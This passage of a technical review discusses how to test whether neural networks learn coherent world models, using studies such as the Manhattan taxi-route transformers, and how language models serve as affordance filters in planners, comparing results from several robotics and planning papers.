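A neural network's correct predictions may come from a model of the world or from patterns that happen to work on familiar cases, and it is harder to tell which than it would be with written rules, which anyone can read. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops a test for this and applies it to taxi routes in Manhattan.

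They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on sequences of directions such as "north, north, east". Each sequence began with the starting point and destination. One training set contained the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, another the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third random walks. All the networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. The network trained on the first set found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

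Predicting a legal next move can be very easy, however. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are almost never full.

Their test uses the *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, a classic result about systems with a finite number of states. Two states are really different only if some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other. In the disc game, it may take hundreds of moves to reveal the difference. This gives two requirements for a network with a coherent map:

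- *Compression*: if two routes lead to the same intersection and the trip has the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. A pair of routes scores 1 if the test finds no difference and 0 otherwise.
- *Distinction*: if two routes lead to different states, the network should allow the continuations that are legal from only one of them. *Recall* is the share of these continuations that it finds, and *precision* is the share of the differences it makes that are real.

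The researchers then added detours by replacing the network's chosen turn at random points with another legal turn from which it could still reach the destination.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
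| Valid trips, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid trips, 50% replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the routes the random-walk network generated. It included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just random.

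The coherence scores are harsh because a network counts as allowing a turn only if it gives the turn a probability above 1%. A network trained on shortest routes learns to give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, so it can fail to "allow" a street even if it correctly represents that the street exists. A tiny difference in probability can also make a pair of routes fail the compression test. The detour results don't have this weakness. A single unexpected turn doesn't change the streets, but after one the first two networks often could no longer produce a legal route to the destination.

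The study tested pre-trained language models only on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. The eight models scored between 8% and 53% on this measure. All eight are now old, and the result is better evidence of how models judge partial information than of whether they can predict what actions do.

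In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later studied what a trained network learns most easily from a little new data. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn other quantities that depend on those mechanics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which it did poorly. When they searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law.

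The force test is somewhat unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so even a perfect predictor of orbits might lack the information needed to calculate the force. A search for formulas will also return something strange if the force predictions are mostly noise. But the network also did badly on a broader set of simple quantities, so what it had learned probably wasn't organised around Newton's variables.

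### Partial model or shortcuts

Under the broad definition that Richens and colleagues use, a set of shortcuts counts as a partial model if it makes accurate predictions for a definite set of state–action pairs. To qualify, the shortcuts must be accurate for those pairs regardless of how the agent reached the state.

The taxi network trained on shortest routes fails this test. Its predictions about whether a street leads north from an intersection depend on how the taxi got there, which has no bearing on the answer. The network can be described as a local model in Talvitie and Singh's sense, with efficient trips as its histories of interest, but a planner would have little use for it. A search constantly tries moves that a good driver wouldn't make, and those moves take the network outside those histories.

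The random-walk network comes much closer, giving valid directions on 97% of trips even when half its turns were replaced. It must therefore have learned most of the relevant streets well enough to handle unusual routes. It still treated many equivalent histories differently, which suggests that it stores some knowledge more than once.

The board game Othello is a less clear case. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to write out the board. The boards often contained mistakes, but they frequently allowed the same moves as the true board. The researchers suggest that the networks recover "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal next.

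This summary of the board seems like an affordance model, because it keeps the possible moves and drops other details. But two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later, so a planner can't use such a summary to look far ahead. The original networks probably keep more information, since they predict mostly legal moves throughout a game. The fine-tuning experiment shows which features a network uses most readily for a new task, but the network may still contain other information.

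A tester can distinguish a partial model from shortcuts by bringing the agent to the same state by an ordinary route and by a strange one, then asking about the same action. An agent with a partial model should give the same answer both times. With a language model, the tester can describe one arrangement of blocks through two different sequences of moves, or give the blocks unfamiliar names. *From Word to World* reports a related, encouraging result: its fine-tuned models supported nearly the same success rates as the real ALFWorld even when the rooms had new layouts or were of a new type, so the models hadn't just memorised floor plans.

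Changing a rule is a more demanding test. The detours in the taxi study left every street open, whereas a blocked road changes what an action does. The taxi networks could not be told about such a change, but a language model can. Suppose the green block has become too heavy for the gripper. On the three-block table, ten of the 30 moves that used to work now fail, and the other 20 should work as before. If the model still predicts that green moves, it is relying on what usually happens. If it starts making mistakes about red and blue, its knowledge of one block isn't well separated from its knowledge of the others.

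A model could fail this second test and still be a good partial model of the original table. But it would have to learn again whenever something changed, and some change is inevitable because parts such as a robot's gripper wear out.

### Do models predict better where actions work?

If language models are naturally partial world models, they should predict the results of afforded actions better than those of other actions. People mostly write about actions that did something, and the theorem by Khetarpal and colleagues guarantees accurate predictions only for affordances.

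No published study seems to have made this comparison. Khetarpal and colleagues report how well a search performed with and without affordances, but not how accurate the predictions were for each kind of action. The data from the 2024 text games don't allow the comparison either, because Wang and colleagues collected only actions that the games listed as valid.

The closest evidence, from *GlobeBench*, points the other way. Models were right 53% of the time when the program returned an error or blocked the action, and 16% when the action succeeded. They predicted an error for only about 1% of the actions that succeeded, so the difference wasn't due to expecting failure everywhere. But almost all the failing actions came from short, simple items, and the difference shrank to 4.6 percentage points among items built from the same templates. Saban and colleagues also count any accepted command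 as a success, whether or not it achieves an intent.

The benchmark *EnvSimBench* (2026) has a more suitable design because it separates actions that fail, actions that succeed without changing anything and actions that change the state. However, the model receives the full state and the program code that will run, so the benchmark mainly tests whether the model can follow written instructions. It doesn't show which parts of the world a model knows from pre-training.

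Failure is often easy to predict, and a fair comparison has to account for that. On the three-block table, if failed moves change nothing, a program that always predicts no change is right for 87 of the 117 state–action pairs (74%), but it is wrong about every move a planner could use.

A simulated table would suit this experiment. The researchers would fix the intents and the tolerance beforehand, use the simulator to label every state–action pair as afforded or not, and ask the language model to predict the next state for each pair. They would give the model the full arrangement, so it wouldn't need to remember anything, but wouldn't tell it whether the move works. If the outcomes were random, the model would have to give probabilities, and the error would be the total variation distance between its probabilities and the simulator's.

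A fair test would compare failures that move blocks, such as a tower collapsing when the robot pulls out the bottom block, with afforded moves that change the positions of just as many blocks. It should also include some moves that work but that people rarely describe, such as pushing one block with another. Otherwise, models might predict the effects of afforded moves better only because the sentences describing them are more familiar.

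It would help to report false successes, such as predicting that a covered block can be lifted, separately from other errors. A false success can ruin a plan, while most searches will never depend on exactly how a tower falls.

If the models are more accurate on afforded moves after this matching, an affordance filter would improve a planner's predictions and shorten its search. If they are equally accurate, the filter could still prevent false successes and shorten the search. It might lower the average accuracy of the remaining predictions, because it would remove the moves where nothing happens, which are the easiest to predict.

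## Planning with a language model that filters actions

An affordance filter can shorten a planner's search even if it doesn't make the remaining predictions more accurate. In 2026 Khetarpal and colleagues proved a theorem about how much the filter shortens the search, then tested a language model as the filter in a simulated tabletop environment. Other researchers have used language models to narrow the choices of robots, web agents and classical planners, and some of their results show what happens when the filter is wrong.

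### How much a shorter list saves

The theorem concerns the blind search from the background section, which draws random sequences of $L$ intents until it finds the only sequence that works. With $n = 50$ intents and $L = 6$, this takes $50^6$ trials on average, or about 15.6 billion. If the search draws only from a list of $k = 5$ intents that includes all the necessary ones, it takes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ trials on average.

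Because the search never succeeds if the list lacks a necessary intent, Khetarpal and colleagues let the agent leave the list with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step:

$$P(I) = \begin{cases} (1-\varepsilon)/k & \text{if } I \text{ is on the list} \\ \varepsilon/(n-k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With one missing intent, the chance of drawing the right sequence is $\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{5}\right)^5 \times \frac{\varepsilon}{45}$. This is highest at $\varepsilon = 1/6$, where the search takes about 2.1 million trials on average. But the agent doesn't know how many intents are missing, so it can't choose the best $\varepsilon$ in advance. Before each trial, it draws $\varepsilon$ at random from $2L+3$ evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Khetarpal and colleagues call this model adaptive, although the agent doesn't adjust $\varepsilon$ in response to its failures.

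They proved that the adaptive model needs at most $e(2L+3)$ times as many trials as the best fixed $\varepsilon$, where $e$ is about 2.718. The factor $e$ comes from the spacing of the values. One of them is close enough to the best that using it divides the probability of each step by at most $1 + 1/L$, and the probability of the whole $L$-step sequence by at most $(1+1/L)^L$, which is always less than $e$. The factor $2L+3$ comes from the agent drawing this value in one trial out of $2L+3$. For $L = 6$ the product is about 41, so with one missing intent the search takes at most about 86 million trials.

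The actual number of trials is lower, because other values of $\varepsilon$ also work fairly well. The table gives the average number for the same example, calculated from the formulas in the proof.

| Steps of the solution not on the list | List alone | Best fixed $\varepsilon$ | Random $\varepsilon$ | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,625 | 15,625 | 92,000 | 637,000 |
| 1 | never succeeds | 2.1 million | 6.4 million | 86 million |
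| 2 | never succeeds | 58 million | 142 million | 2.4 billion |
| 4 | never succeeds | 4.7 billion | 11.5 billion | 190 billion |
| 6 | never succeeds | 8.3 billion | 49 billion | 339 billion |

Drawing from all 50 intents equally takes 15.6 billion trials in every row. The search with the random $\varepsilon$ is shorter than this as long as the list covers at least two of the six steps. With a useless list, it is about three times as long.

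Blind guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a search that keeps track of the states it has visited doesn't have to try every sequence. On the three-block table, such a search makes at most 117 predictions, however long the solution is.

The list in the theorem is also the same in every state, so it isn't quite an affordance filter. On the three-block table, a fixed list that covers every task must include all nine moves, because each is necessary for some task. For example, only one move puts red on green. A filter that uses the current arrangement keeps only 2.3 moves on average.

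### The tabletop experiment

The experiment uses a robot arm with a gripper in the physics simulator PyBullet. The instruction is to move the blocks close to each other, and there are three, five or seven blocks. Khetarpal and colleagues compared three planners:

- The full-model planner considers every action. A pre-trained, text-only language model predicts the next state from the present state, the action and four worked examples.
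- The filtered planner first asks the same language model which actions the table affords, and then asks it to predict the results of those actions only.
- The third planner uses the same predictor, but a program supplies a correct list of affordances.

The prompt for the language-model filter contains four hand-written rules, which amount to the following:

1. The robot can move a block only if a block of that colour is present and has nothing on top of it.
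2. It can place a block at another block's coordinates if they match exactly and the colour is present.
3. It can also do so if the new position overlaps the other block enough.
4. It can place a block anywhere that no other block occupies.

Each planner uses the simple tree search from the background section, with at most four simulations of up to ten states. The true reward function scores every predicted state, so the language model never has to determine whether the blocks are close enough. The three-block results are averages over four runs with different random seeds.

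| Planner, three blocks | Search score | Simulations | Language-model calls | Moves to finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| Language-model filter | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Correct filter | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The search score is the average reward the planner found in its simulations. The full-model planner found no reward, and the robot never finished within the ten-move limit. With the correct filter, the robot finished in two moves, probably the fewest possible in most cases, since moving two blocks next to the third is enough.

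The language-model filter didn't reduce the number of calls. The full-model planner made 40, one for each of ten states in four simulations. The filtered planner stopped after fewer simulations, but it seems to have needed two calls per step, one to list the actions and one to predict a result. The number of calls fell only when a program listed the actions. The full-model planner and the planner with the language-model filter made nearly the same number of calls, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect.

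With five and seven blocks, Khetarpal and colleagues tested only the first two planners. The figures after ± are standard deviations over four runs.

| Blocks | Planner | Average score in the search tree | Reward in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Full model | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.25 |
| 5 | Language-model filter | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 1.56 ± 0.45 |
| 7 | Full model | −0.01 ± 0.06 | −0.84 ± 0.11 |
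| 7 | Language-model filter | 0.02 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.62 |

The rough 95% interval for the gain in reward is 0.1 to 1.4 with five blocks and 0.1 to 2.0 with seven. The filter probably helped, but four runs are too few to tell how much.

### Where the gain came from

Both planners use the same language model to predict outcomes, so the filter must account for the difference in their results. But much of the information the filter relied on was in the four rules, which the language model only had to apply. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a language model can apply written preconditions well enough to help a search, but much weaker evidence that pre-training teaches a model which moves are possible.

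Two further comparisons would help separate these. Removing the rules from the filter's prompt would show what the model knows without them. Putting the rules in the predictor's prompt and leaving the search unfiltered would show whether the predictor could use them just as well by predicting that impossible moves fail.

A program applied the rules better than the language model did, and with fewer calls. The best reason to use a language model anyway is probably convenience. Someone can write rules like these in a few minutes, but turning them into code may be hard in a messier setting than a table of blocks.

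In the seven-block results, the average scores in the two search trees are almost the same, yet the rewards in the test environment differ by about 1. The filter may have helped mainly by stopping the robot from attempting impossible moves, and done little for the search. A robot that picked at random from the filtered list would test this explanation. Asking the language model for a complete plan without search would also be a useful comparison, and current models could probably manage this for three blocks. Khetarpal and colleagues report neither comparison.

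They present the larger tables as a test of whether affordances carry over to related tasks, but only the number of blocks changes. The instruction, the gripper and the physics stay the same. A better test would keep the filter and change the task, for example to building a tower or clearing one side of the table. The experiments also don't test their first theorem.

### A wrong filter ruins a perfect simulator

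In another experiment, on stacking three blocks, Khetarpal and colleagues used the simulator as the world model, so every prediction was correct, and varied the accuracy of the filter. The search did worse as the filter became less accurate, and badly wrong filters led to what the researchers call catastrophic failures, especially when the search budget was small. If the filter removes a move the plan needs, the search never considers that move, and correct predictions can't make up for it.

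The random $\varepsilon$ from the theorem is meant for this problem, but in the main experiment the planner considers only the moves on the filter's list. Occasionally trying a move off the list probably wouldn't help much with so small a budget, since four simulations of ten steps draw at most 40 actions. In the example with 50 intents and one missing, an agent with $\varepsilon = 1/6$ draws the missing intent on average once in 270 steps. It has about a 14% chance of drawing that intent at least once in 40 steps, and it would also have to do so at the right moment. The theorem guarantees that the search succeeds eventually, but that could take millions of trials, and here every step takes at least one call to a language model.

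### Why the search budget matters

Restricting only the planning to an affordance set raised the success rate in the tabletop task but not in the 2021 taxi study. This is probably because the taxi planner used value iteration, which considers every available action, while the tabletop planner ran four random simulations, which cover only a tiny part of the possibilities.

Suppose three blocks are separate, and the goal is a tower with red on green on blue. The shortest solution is to put green on blue and then red on green. A rollout that picks randomly from all nine moves starts with these two moves one time in 81. The filter leaves only the moves that work, which number six at the start and three after green is on blue, so a filtered rollout starts with the solution one time in 18. Over four rollouts, the filter raises the chance that at least one starts with the solution from 5% to 20%.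 Value iteration would find the tower with or without the filter.

The advantage should therefore shrink as language models get cheaper and planners can run more simulations. It would last longer if the filter also removed actions whose results the predictor gets wrong, since those errors can lead to bad plans however many simulations the planner runs.

### Other sources of affordances

An earlier robot planner, SayCan (2022), also combined a language model with a separate judgement of what is possible. It multiplies two scores for each action. A language model scores how sensible the action would be as the next step, and a function trained by reinforcement learning estimates whether the action is feasible in the current situation. The robot takes the action with the highest product and repeats the process. On SayCan's own set of instructions, 81% of its plans succeeded.

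According to Li and colleagues, RAP, the 2023 tree-search system by Hao and colleagues, used a 33-billion-parameter model and beat GPT-4 on block problems when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning without search. Khetarpal and colleagues regard RAP as similar to their full model because it samples a fixed number of actions without using affordances. On blocks, though, RAP got its valid moves from the rules of the domain, which makes it more like their planner with the correct filter. Its success there supports the view that even a weak predictor can be useful if something else rules out impossible moves.

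*AutoGPT+P* (Birr, Pohl et al., 2024) gives a robot a table of what each kind of object affords. ChatGPT filled in the table beforehand. A vision system detects the objects in a scene, the table gives their affordances, a language model translates the instruction into a formal goal, and a classical planner finds the plan. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to list an object's affordances, it found 67% of the correct ones, and 59% of its answers were right. Breaking the task into simple yes/no questions raised these figures to 91% and 87%. Models in the planning benchmarks were also better at checking possible actions than at listing them.

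On the SayCan instructions, this system produced successful plans 98% of the time, compared with 81% for SayCan. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from affordances, since the classical planner and a newer language model must also have helped. The rate was 40% with GPT-3.5, and 78% with GPT-4 but without automatic feedback on errors in the goal. The complete system succeeded 79% of the time on 150 new scenarios, many with missing objects.

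Affordances were more clearly useful for finding substitutes, such as a cup when there is no glass. In scenes with 70 objects, GPT-4 chose an acceptable substitute 67% of the time when asked for one directly, and 80% when it first identified the affordances the task needed. GPT-3.5 improved from 33% to 80%.

### Asking only when the plan depends on it

A planner can make fewer calls to the language model by checking an affordance only when the plan requires it. *Open-World Planning via Lifted Regression with LLM-Inferred Affordances for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that works backwards from the goal, using placeholders for objects. To put a clean plate in a drawer, for example, the robot has to find a plate and something that can clean it. Once the robot has picked up a plate and seen a table, an apple and a sink, the planner queries GPT-4o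 about which of the three can clean a plate.

The method completed 95% of tasks in the household game ALFWorld, using about 500 tokens of language-model text per task. ReAct, in which the language model alternates between reasoning and acting, completed 70% and used about 40,000 tokens per task. An ordinary forward planner that also got its affordances from GPT-4o completed only 35%. It needed a full list of affordances before it could start, and Liu and colleagues attribute its low score to the length of that list, which gives the model many more chances to make a mistake.

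They also varied the source of the affordances while keeping the planner the same. They built the second and third benchmarks below, which require more varied knowledge of what objects can do.

| Source of affordances | ALFWorld | ALFWorld-Afford | Tabletop-Afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 81% | 83% |
| Correct affordances | 100% | 98% | 100% |

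This is better evidence for the value of a language model's own knowledge than the tabletop experiment, because the prompt contains no rule saying that sinks clean plates. But the planner in the first row lacks a full world model. It treats every action as working on every object, so it may try to clean a plate with an apple. A planner whose model correctly predicted that this would fail would avoid it without a filter.

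Some of GPT-4o's errors were sensible suggestions that the game doesn't support. The robot can correct such errors by trying the action, because the planner records failed affordances and doesn't use them again. When it kept its knowledge between attempts, the success rates after three attempts were 99%, 91% and 91%.

### Affordances as code

If a language model writes a program that finds the affordances, the agent can run it in every state without calling the model again. Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues (2025) tried this on simple web pages in *Cracking the Code of Action*. At each step, an agent chooses one of four mouse actions and one of 1,024 screen positions, so it has 4,096 possible actions, and nearly all of them are useless. GPT-4o looks at screenshots and names general intents, such as clicking on a tab. It then identifies the relevant objects and writes a program to find them in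 new screenshots. A second model criticizes the program, and the researchers choose the best version using five screenshots they labelled by hand.

The program restricts the choices of an agent that learns by trial and error, so this experiment tests learning rather than planning. Cherif and colleagues report that after 1,000 steps the agent was more than ten times as sample-efficient with the filter as without it. They compared the two on 23 tasks, most of them chosen because the programs had scored well. The comparison therefore shows how much a good filter helps, but not how often GPT-4o can write one. They acknowledge that the agent fails if the program leaves out too many of the actions the agent needs.

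A filter written for one goal also helped with another. In one task the agent has to click whichever of two buttons the instruction names, and in another it has to click both in order. The screen looks the same in both tasks, so they share the same affordances. On the second task, the agent succeeded 3% of the time without a filter, 16% with the program written for that task, and 24% with the program written for the first. On a task with many checkboxes, however, where the agent still has to work out which of the clickable boxes to choose, its success rate stayed below 1% with either program.

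*GATS* (2026) describes another way to reduce calls to a language model. Its planner uses an action's written preconditions and effects if it has them, and otherwise relies on what happened when the agent tried the action before. It calls the model only when it has neither.

### When the filter leaves out something necessary

Experiments with larger planning problems show how often a filter removes every solution. In *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) had GPT-5 simplify problems for a classical planner. Such a planner usually lists every combination of action and objects before it searches, and the list may contain hundreds of thousands of entries. Before this step, GPT-5 read each problem and deleted the objects, action types and properties that seemed irrelevant to the goal.

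In one domain, filtering cut the average number of actions from 385,000 to 17,000 and average solving time from 696 seconds to 28, though plan costs rose by about a third. But 36 of the 175 problems no longer led to a valid plan after filtering. The planner solved 139 problems with the filter and 161 without it. All 25 filtered problems in the blocks domain still led to valid plans, but only eight of 25 did in a farming domain.

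The planner solved ten problems with the filter that were too hard for it without one. A planner that tried both versions of each problem would therefore have solved 171 of the 175. This is a practical alternative to the random $\varepsilon$ and requires one extra run of the planner. It works only if the unfiltered problem is small enough to attempt, as most of these were.

GPT-5 was judging relevance here, which is harder than judging whether an action is possible, because knowing that an object is irrelevant requires knowing something about the solution. An affordance filter needs only the present state, and if it is correct, it never removes a move that the robot could use. However, it keeps many moves that don't help the robot reach its goal.

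Filters that keep only the most promising moves have the same problem. In *PAC-CF*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model with 14 billion parameters to score possible next stops on tours of 50 cities. When the best next city wasn't the nearest one, a search that kept the four highest-scoring options discarded the best city 64% of the time, even after the researchers averaged 16 scores for each option. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't correct consistent errors in the model's scores.

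Their remedy is to measure how wrong the scores tend to be. They run the search without their filter on a set of practice tasks and record, for each task, the largest gap that arose between the top score and the best score among options that could still lead to a solution. They then set a threshold that would have kept such an option available throughout about 95% of the tasks, and discard only options that trail the top score by more than that. On block problems, this raised the success rate by one to three percentage points, depending on the budget, and reduced the number of requests by 2% to 6% among runs that finished within the budget. So a filter that rarely discards a solution may not reduce requests much, at least when it relies on scores like these. One could set the strictness of an affordance filter in the same way, given practice tasks with known solutions.

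A third safeguard is to add a few moves that don't depend on the language model. *SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026) does this for a robot that retrieves and places objects on a crowded shelf. The robot can push or pull each of 8 to 16 objects in four directions, which gives 32 to 64 possible actions. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggests up to three groups of objects to move and a direction for each group. Simple geometric rules add other moves, such as pulling forward the object in front of the target. A separately trained network predicts the results, and a tree search chooses the next move.

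In simulation, the robot succeeded in 80.8% of tasks with the language model's suggestions and in 74.6% with the geometric rules alone. The standard errors are 3.5 and 3.9 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The geometric rules also filter actions, apparently quite well, so neither version is an unfiltered search. Looking two moves ahead instead of one made a larger difference, raising the success rate from 70.6% to 80.8%.
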